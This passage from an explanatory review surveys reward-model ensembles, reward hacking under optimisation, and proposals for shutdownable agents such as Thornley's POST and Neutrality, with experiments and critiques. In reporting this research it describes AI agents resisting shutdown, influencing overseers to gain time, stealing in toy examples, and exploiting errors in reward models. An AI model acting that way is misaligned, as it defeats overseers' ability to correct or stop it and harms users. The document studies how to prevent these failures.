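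(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five members, a spread of 1 and independent errors, the variance is 0.2, and the limit for the best of a million options falls from 5.3 to about 2.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 and the limit falls only to about 4.1. Adding more members of the same kind cannot bring the limit below about 3.7, because they all share part of their error.

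The agent can't detect a shared error by checking whether the committee members agree. If five members all give a site 10, the site may be worth 10, or it may be worth 7 and all five may overrate it by 3, and the scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds generally, so the agent needs outside evidence or further assumptions to find a shared error.

### Which errors each rule lets through

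The experiments on strong optimisation described below mostly test averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement. The comparison here of products, votes, vetoes and maximality relies on examples rather than experiments.

Suppose u1 and u2 estimate the same value on a common scale. The true value of C is 7 and that of D is 4. Both members score C correctly, but at least one overrates D. The table shows how large the error must be before each rule goes wrong.

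| Rule | Only u1 overrates D | Both overrate D equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Picks D above 6 | Picks D above 3 |
| Product, with a default of (0, 0) | Picks D above 8.25 | Picks D above 3 |
| Minimum | Never picks D | Picks D above 3 |
| Vote | Ties above 3 | Picks D above 3 |
| Veto, starting with C | Never swaps C for D | Swaps above 3 |
| Maximality | Keeps both above 3 | Keeps only D above 3 |

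The rules differ a great deal when one member is wrong and not at all when both are.

A large enough error by one member can make a sum go wrong. With five members, the error must exceed five times D's real shortfall of 3. The sum is therefore safe only if something, such as a cap on scores, limits how large each error can be.

The product is more resistant to large errors. If one of five members with equal exponents overestimates its gain from an option by a factor of 100, the product rises only by a factor of about 2.5. But the product is sensitive to small errors when a member's gain over the default is close to zero. An option that gives one member no gain has a true product of 0, but a slight overestimate of that gain can make the option win if the other members gain enough.

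The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the option. It is less reliable than the average when every member makes errors of ordinary size, because the lowest of five scores is noisier than their average. Suppose five members with independent errors score a million equally good options. The best average is about 2.2 points above a typical average, while the best minimum is about 2.7 points above a typical minimum. A better option has to overcome that lead, which comes only from error, so the average chooses better here.

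In a majority vote between two options, only the number of members who are wrong matters, however large their errors. Suppose there are a million options and each of five members badly overrates one in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, about 5,000 options are overrated by at least one member, but there is only about a 1% chance that three or more members overrate the same option. If they all make the same mistakes, all five overrate the same thousand or so options. Voting for favourites is less safe than comparing pairs, because each member's favourite out of a million is likely to be an option it overrates.

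The veto has the same strength as the minimum and doesn't need a common scale. But it depends on the starting option being acceptable, since a member that underrates an improvement can block it. Errors can also accumulate if the members re-estimate each option at every offer. Suppose every new site is half a point worse than the last, but both members overrate whatever is new by one point. They will approve every swap, and after ten swaps the planner will have lost five points.

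Maximality gives the least protection against one mistaken member. An option stays on the list if a single member rates it highly enough, and each member's top-rated option stays unless there is a tie. If two members score a million options independently, about 14 remain, including each member's top-rated option, which is the one that member is most likely to have overrated. Safety then depends on how the agent chooses from the list. Picking at random will sometimes select an overrated option, and picking the option with the highest total score has the same weakness as using the sum from the start.

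All of this assumes that the members estimate the same thing. If u1 measures housing and u2 measures wildlife, u2 can't correct a mistake about housing. Suppose a riverside site's true values are (2, 9), but u1 omits the flooding and gives it 8 for housing. The site now appears to beat C on both counts, so every rule in the table selects it over C. A planner with several values therefore needs several independent estimates of each.

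### Experiments on ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to give better responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns from their choices how to score any response. The developers can then generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score (*best-of-n*), or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. An *ensemble* of reward models is a committee whose members all estimate the same thing.

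Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify an error in the score. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength λ, for departing from the original language model. At the optimum of this training, each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ), and the results are rescaled so they sum to 1 (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*). If the reward model overrates a response by 5 points, the error multiplies that response's odds relative to a correctly scored one by about 150 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.5.

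Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that when n reward models are averaged, the gap between the result and the ideal shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. This can't hold for models that share an error, because the variance of their average never falls to zero.

In the first experiments, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained five smaller ones on its judgements. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, then selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With these noisy labels, selecting by the average score eventually led to worse responses, but selecting by the minimum, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, did not. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules prevented the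 decline only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They compared ensembles whose members had separate initial training with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage. On a summarisation task, best-of-n responses chosen by the average of five separately trained members beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members with the same initial training and 85.3% for a typical single model. They found that taking the minimum score worked less well overall than the other rules, although it did slightly better than the average for smaller models on this task.

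But even separately trained members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble's average, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member had learned to reward these habits, so combining their scores didn't correct the errors.

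Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum for 13 and the best single judge for 9. The one-problem difference between the average and the minimum is very weak evidence about which is better. The evidence that using several judges helps is stronger, since the average of all five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single judge. But in a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

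Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the judges' errors by checking them against outside evidence. Their 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful limit, and they estimate that it would take about 100,000. Outside evidence is even harder to find for open-ended questions, where two more judges from different model families tended to disagree about which responses were better.

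*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested a reward model that merges eight specialised parts into one. Reinforcement learning with this model generally led to better responses than combining the scores of four separate models by taking their average, taking their minimum or penalising disagreement. Response quality still peaked and then declined. Fu and Xue measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so they may have missed errors that all the models shared.

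### Penalising unfamiliar options

If members make the same mistakes mainly on unusual options, an agent could avoid those options even when its members agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this idea with a single reward model in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network predicts the features poorly for unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they selected from 512 responses.

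| Selection method | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, although the second network was trained only on school mathematics. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model's score altogether worked best. This is a failure of the reward model, but it also shows that the method depends on good answers looking ordinary. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because it didn't follow the usual format. A planner using this method would also tend to reject an excellent site that was unlike any it had seen.

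Caution in training may make later optimisation more harmful. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model with different penalties for departing from the original. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and compared the reward models' scores with accuracy in mathematics. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 for the least conservative version to 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They suggest that conservative training makes responses less varied, so later training has fewer ways to make real improvements.

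The evidence for this is thin. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three settings on one family of models, and the more conservative versions also had a stronger penalty in the later training, so we can't tell which stage made the difference. Their measure counts only the periods when the reward models' scores had risen more from their starting levels than accuracy had, but for most of the training accuracy had risen more. The variety of responses was almost the same in all three versions before the later training. The proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty should make responses more varied, not less. The result justifies testing cautious training under later optimisation, but it doesn't yet give us reason to expect such training to backfire.

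### Stopping early

An agent can also limit the damage by optimising less, which in best-of-n means generating fewer responses. In Yu and colleagues' test on school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3% before falling to 71.5%, so stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of almost eight percentage points. It is hard to know when to stop without seeing the true values.

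In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule for small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised a proxy harder. They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point that records how often the program takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction through it.

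The program starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When it reaches a side, the program can't continue straight ahead, so it slides along the side in whichever direction most increases the proxy. This new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

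The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction can't lower any reward within θ of the proxy if φ + θ is at most 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the program should stop when it falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, for example, the program stops when a step gains less than half as much as the steepest possible step of the same length.

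This method applies the veto rule to an infinitely large committee, which contains every reward function within θ of the proxy. The program stops when the next step could lower the value of at least one of these functions. The max-min method of Liu and colleagues, described with the other rules that protect the worst-off member, uses a similar committee.

Early stopping prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising after the program stopped. The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designers assumed, the result can be as bad as it would have been without the rule.

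### Diminishing returns

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that strong optimisation is less dangerous when each member has diminishing returns. In his example, a robot can spend its time in a left square or a right one. It has 50.1% credence that only time on the left is valuable and 49.9% that only time on the right is. If every turn is worth the same, the robot maximises expected value by staying on the left forever, even though the two credences differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If each extra turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, it keeps returning to both.

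The same applies to a planner dividing a budget between housing and wildlife, with the same credences in u1 and u2. If each pound does as much good as the last, all the money goes to housing. If the value of spending on each cause grows with the logarithm of the amount spent, housing gets 50.1% and wildlife 49.9%. A small mistake in the credences then causes only a small mistake in the budget. Nash's bargaining rule has this property because it maximises a sum of logarithms.

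Compromises can have a similar effect even without diminishing returns. When C is available, it is best over a wide range of credences, so small changes in them don't affect the choice. With only A and B available, the choice flips when the credence in u1 crosses 0.5.

The planner still has to know how quickly returns diminish. If it is unsure and averages several possible curves, the one that flattens most slowly will dominate the average when the amounts are large. The planner could then make almost the same mistake as one that assumed no diminishing returns at all.

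Armstrong's argument also requires the committee to include the true value and give it enough weight. He thought meeting this condition was probably the most important problem. The later ensemble experiments didn't test diminishing returns, but they support his concern about missing values. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all favoured lists and long summaries, and none represented what people lost as these habits spread. Diminishing returns would have slowed this spread only if applied to the habits themselves. Similarly, if both of the planner's members leave out flooding, giving them diminishing returns won't keep the houses off the flood plain.

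## Unranked options as a reason to defer or accept shutdown

If both of the planner's utility functions leave out flooding, someone else has to notice the mistake and stop the building work. Some researchers think an AI system with a blind spot like this would be easier to stop if it left certain options unranked. It might then have a reason to ask a person, or no reason to keep itself running.

### Ethical principles that form a cycle

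Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every outcome. The argument starts from theorems about comparing populations of different sizes, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that uses four principles many people find plausible.

1. At least one population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
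2. Making those people happier and adding others whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if everyone in it is only slightly better off than the people added.
4. If two populations are equal in size and each has no inequality, the one with happier people is better.

If we add many people with lives barely worth living to the first population, then spread welfare equally and raise everyone's welfare slightly, the result is better than the first population by the last three principles. But its members' lives are still barely worth living, so the first population is at least as good by the first principle. No complete, transitive ranking satisfies all four principles.

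An incomplete ranking can avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two unranked, because if it kept three of the four, transitivity would determine the fourth. An agent could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles in the cycle, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more.

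Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. Philosophers often respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a disputed choice into a powerful system. When such a system can't rank its options, it could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or ask a person. Eckersley admits none of these is ideal.

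Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain of will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of those objectives. Both conjectures are unproven, and the exception in the second may include people who could shut the agent down. If switching off the planner's software would lower both u1 and u2, the software prefers to stay on, even if it leaves many building sites unranked.

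### Preferences between lives of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that an agent leave options unranked when they differ in when it is shut down. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

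If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, a small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and a small improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Under POST, no improvement to either trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer one to the other.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This differs from Wentworth's model, in which an agent without a preference keeps what it has.

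Thornley rejects the objection that an agent that chooses at random between lengths of time before shutdown would probably resist shutdown half the time. He argues that real choices are between lotteries, and that a competent agent will think every length possible whatever it does. In the following example, the agent cares only about making paperclips.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
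|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown only because resisting gives it a better chance of running longer. For any given shutdown time, it makes one fewer paperclip if it resists. Thornley wants the agent to ignore the better chance of running longer and therefore allow shutdown.

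### From POST to neutrality

The argument first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, concluding that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same possible trajectory lengths. For lotteries with no lengths in common, this follows from Negative Dominance, the axiom that an agent can prefer one lottery to another only if it has a preference between some of their prizes.

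Lotteries that share only some lengths need two more conditions. Suppose one lottery gives $3 and a short life for certain, while another gives a two-thirds chance of $2 and a short life and a one-third chance of $5 and a long life. The first gives a preferred trajectory two-thirds of the time and never a less preferred one, so a preference for it seems natural. Under Thornley's *Non-Arbitrariness* condition, an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries must have preferences in the clearest cases of this kind. But Thornley constructs six lotteries where such an agent would prefer each to the next, and the last to the first. If the agent also meets the second condition, that its preferences never form a cycle, it must have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

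The next condition is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options it has no preference between. If a wheel at an ice cream shop chooses your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make pistachio more likely. Applied to trajectory lengths, this condition gives *Neutrality*: if two lotteries give some chance to the same lengths, and the first is at least as good given each length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the first.

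Under Neutrality, the agent allows shutdown in the paperclip example, because doing so is better by one paperclip in both cases. More generally, the agent never resists shutdown if resisting always leaves it worse off in this way and it never chooses an option over one it prefers. Thornley expects resistance to leave the agent worse off in almost every situation, because it uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have devoted to its goals.

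A committee that compares expected utilities wouldn't behave this way. Suppose both members count paperclips, but one adds 100 points for a late shutdown and the other subtracts 100. If no two trajectories differ by 100 paperclips or more, the members agree on how to rank trajectories of the same length and disagree on how to rank trajectories of different lengths, as POST requires. But the first member's expected utility is 91.8 for resisting shutdown and 11.2 for allowing it, while the second's is −88.2 for resisting and −8.8 for allowing. The two options are therefore unranked, so maximality permits the agent to resist.

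Unranked trajectories are therefore not enough to give an agent reason to defer or accept shutdown. The argument also relies heavily on the condition about costly shifts, and the multi-utility theorem does not apply to agents that meet this condition. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, so no set of utility functions can represent their preferences over lotteries by comparing expected utilities.

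### Useful but reckless

Neutrality alone does not settle many ordinary choices, so Thornley adds conditions that imply a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. For each possible length, the agent calculates an option's expected utility given that length. It then adds up these expected utilities, ignoring how likely its choice makes each length. The sum requires a common scale across lengths, which designers would set by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable lotteries. They could use this scale to make the agent act as if early shutdown had a small, fixed probability.

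The table applies the rule with equal scales to an agent that earns money for its user. The first two options belong to one choice and the last two to another.

| Option | Dollars if shut down early | Dollars if shut down late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a quick profit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 104 |

The agent invests, so it can give up money now for more later. But it also steals, even though stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99% and cuts its expected earnings from about $100 to $3. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way. However, people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

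The agent may also resist shutdown when surviving would be good news about its abilities. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make ten paperclips if it resists and survives, because survival would show that it is powerful. With equal scales, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a half-hearted attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, that effort raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

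A related problem is that the agent might commit itself in advance, for example by building a robot that protects it from shutdown only if things go well. This raises its average earnings given a late shutdown. In one example, the average rises from $2.50 to $3.33 if the robot is free, but falls to $2.33 if the robot costs a dollar, so the agent doesn't build it. Preventing such commitments therefore depends on making them expensive or easy to notice. An agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the off switch, so Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut it down.

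### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and several coauthors proposed a reward that trains agents to satisfy POST. The agent plays a series of short games that look identical to it, and earns less for choosing a game length it has already chosen often. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible in that time. In 2024 they tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown.

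In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train neural-network agents and a language model. A later version of the paper reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models answered multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo, with a better and a worse result available for each of two lengths.

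One of the two main measures, also called neutrality, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The other measure, usefulness, is the average share of the available coins or points that the agent gets, given the length it chose. The table gives scores on tests the agents had not seen in training. The comparison is an ordinary reward for the gridworld agents and the original model for the language models.

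| Agent | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent trained with PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld agent trained with A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The gridworld agents got better at collecting coins on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from overfitting to the training grids. But these scores mainly show that the agents learned to do what they were rewarded for. Whether an agent would also refuse to give something up to delay shutdown is a separate question, which the researchers tested on the language models with 500 new prompts.

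In one prompt, the model is writing a speech and has a 60% chance of early shutdown. It can reduce this chance to 30%, but doing so lowers the speech's score from 4 to 3 if shutdown is early and from 9 to 8 if shutdown is late. Intervening raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would never do it. Training reduced the average probability of intervening from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

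This is a real change in the predicted direction, but it falls well short of neutrality. By Thornley's definition, a model that intervenes 30% of the time lacks a preference. After training, intervening was the most likely answer on fewer than 1% of prompts, down from more than half, so the model would look almost perfectly neutral if it always gave its most likely answer. But it would then stop choosing at random between lengths, and the proposal relies on that random choice.

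The control tests gave mixed results. Qwen favoured intervening when doing so improved the score for both lengths, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to intervene even then, so it may have learned to avoid changing the shutdown time rather than to ignore the shutdown time. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often the model influenced a human overseer to gain time, from 91% to 47%.

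### A person who can't choose

The person an AI system is meant to help may also have unranked options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from the person's choices. The machine can make a change at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the change or switches the machine off.

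Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is always at least as good as the alternatives, because that person will allow a change only if it helps. If the person can make mistakes, the result depends on whether the machine recognises its own uncertainty.

| What the machine believes about the change | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly worth 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
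| It has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10 | 2 | 5 |

Both machines expect the change to be worth 2. The first expects that the person's involvement can only make the outcome worse, so it never defers. The second gains more from the person's knowledge than it loses from the person's mistakes, so it defers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine must represent its uncertainty to stay under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes.

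A person with several utility functions can look fallible without making any mistakes. Suppose software repeatedly asks the planner to choose between A and B and doesn't accept "I can't say". The planner might choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. A machine that assumes the planner has a single utility function will treat one of these answers as an error. If it also has only a single best guess about that function, it will stop deferring. Comparisons used to train reward models often force a choice in this way.

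Benavoli and colleagues let people leave options unranked and have the machine learn several utility functions. The planner's answers are then consistent, and the machine is again always willing to defer to a planner who makes no mistakes. In one simulated example, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to learn two utility functions, though only up to transformations that preserve each function's order. The machine can therefore learn where the functions disagree without learning how to trade one off against the other, and when it defers, the planner still has to choose between A and B.

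The person must also be able to say which kind of doubt they have. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish someone torn between two utility functions from someone with one utility function who can't tell two close options apart. More careful study can settle only the doubt about close options.

### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues use a different method to make a machine obey a shutdown instruction. If the machine adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. For example, if obeying is worth 100 points, the machine will evade shutdown to gain 150 points on its task.

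They therefore give shutdown *lexical priority*. The machine first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The value of shutting down must also depend on what the person said, so that the machine doesn't shut down when told to continue. Benavoli and colleagues note that this dependence is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

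Lexical priority can rank every pair of options, so it doesn't require giving up completeness, but it does give up continuity. Under uncertainty, this can bring back the problem faced by Doug, who gave a tiny credence to the view that no good result could justify a lie. If the machine always prefers a lower chance of disobeying, it will give up any amount of useful work to reduce that chance by even one in a billion. A practical system would need a limit on which risks of disobedience count.

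### What the shutdown theorems show

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether the problem is as hard as its theorems suggest. Under the assumptions of Thornley's earlier theorem, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. But Thorstad points out that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something unpleasant it found on a walk, yet prefer to drop it when told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind ignoring the request.

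Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that led to the best behaviour in training. On that assumption, an agent that learned not to steal ordinary snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Some current language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

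These objections weaken the claim that agents will resist shutdown by default. They weaken Thornley's proposal less, because POST is meant to be a fallback that makes agents safe if training fails to make them care about what people want. The objections do affect how much performance developers should give up for this protection.

Thorstad thinks POST could make agents much less useful. In a gridworld, an agent that satisfies POST will, half the time, ignore the button that delays shutdown, however many coins it could collect with the extra time. It can still get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with agents that run equally long. Thorstad likens the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid.

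Thornley replies to this kind of comparison that the tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, while the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. The agent therefore makes no mistake by its own standards, but its user may still prefer the longer life. Outside gridworlds, the agent needn't choose at random, and under Neutrality+ it can still make long-term investments. It still won't make even a small sacrifice to get more time for valuable work. That part of the loss comes with the safety benefit, since the same refusal keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. People would have to decide when to give it more time.

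### Could the agent complete its preferences?

Ordinary training could undo POST. When an agent can observe everything relevant to its choice, at least one of its best policies involves no random choice, so training may teach it to always pick the same trajectory length. Thornley's method avoids this by hiding the agent's earlier choices. But the language models in the experiments had only one round of this training, on short multiple-choice prompts, so we don't know whether neutrality would survive later training for other goals.

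An agent might also change its own preferences to protect itself from money pumps, or because its members could gain from a contract of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid pumps that exploit incompleteness by making a plan and keeping to it, and Dynamic Strong Maximality also protects against them without a complete ranking. But a neutral agent is also open to pumps that exploit violations of Independence, and Thornley concedes that these could give it a reason to change its preferences. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and expects a neutral agent to choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice in time to shut it down.

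In one sense, Thornley intends the agent's preferences to become complete. Under Neutrality+, the agent ranks all the lotteries it is likely to face in deployment, because each gives some chance to every trajectory length. The unranked trajectories matter mainly in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore how its choices affect the time of shutdown. A complete ranking is therefore compatible with accepting shutdown, as long as later training or self-modification doesn't make the agent start considering those effects when it chooses.
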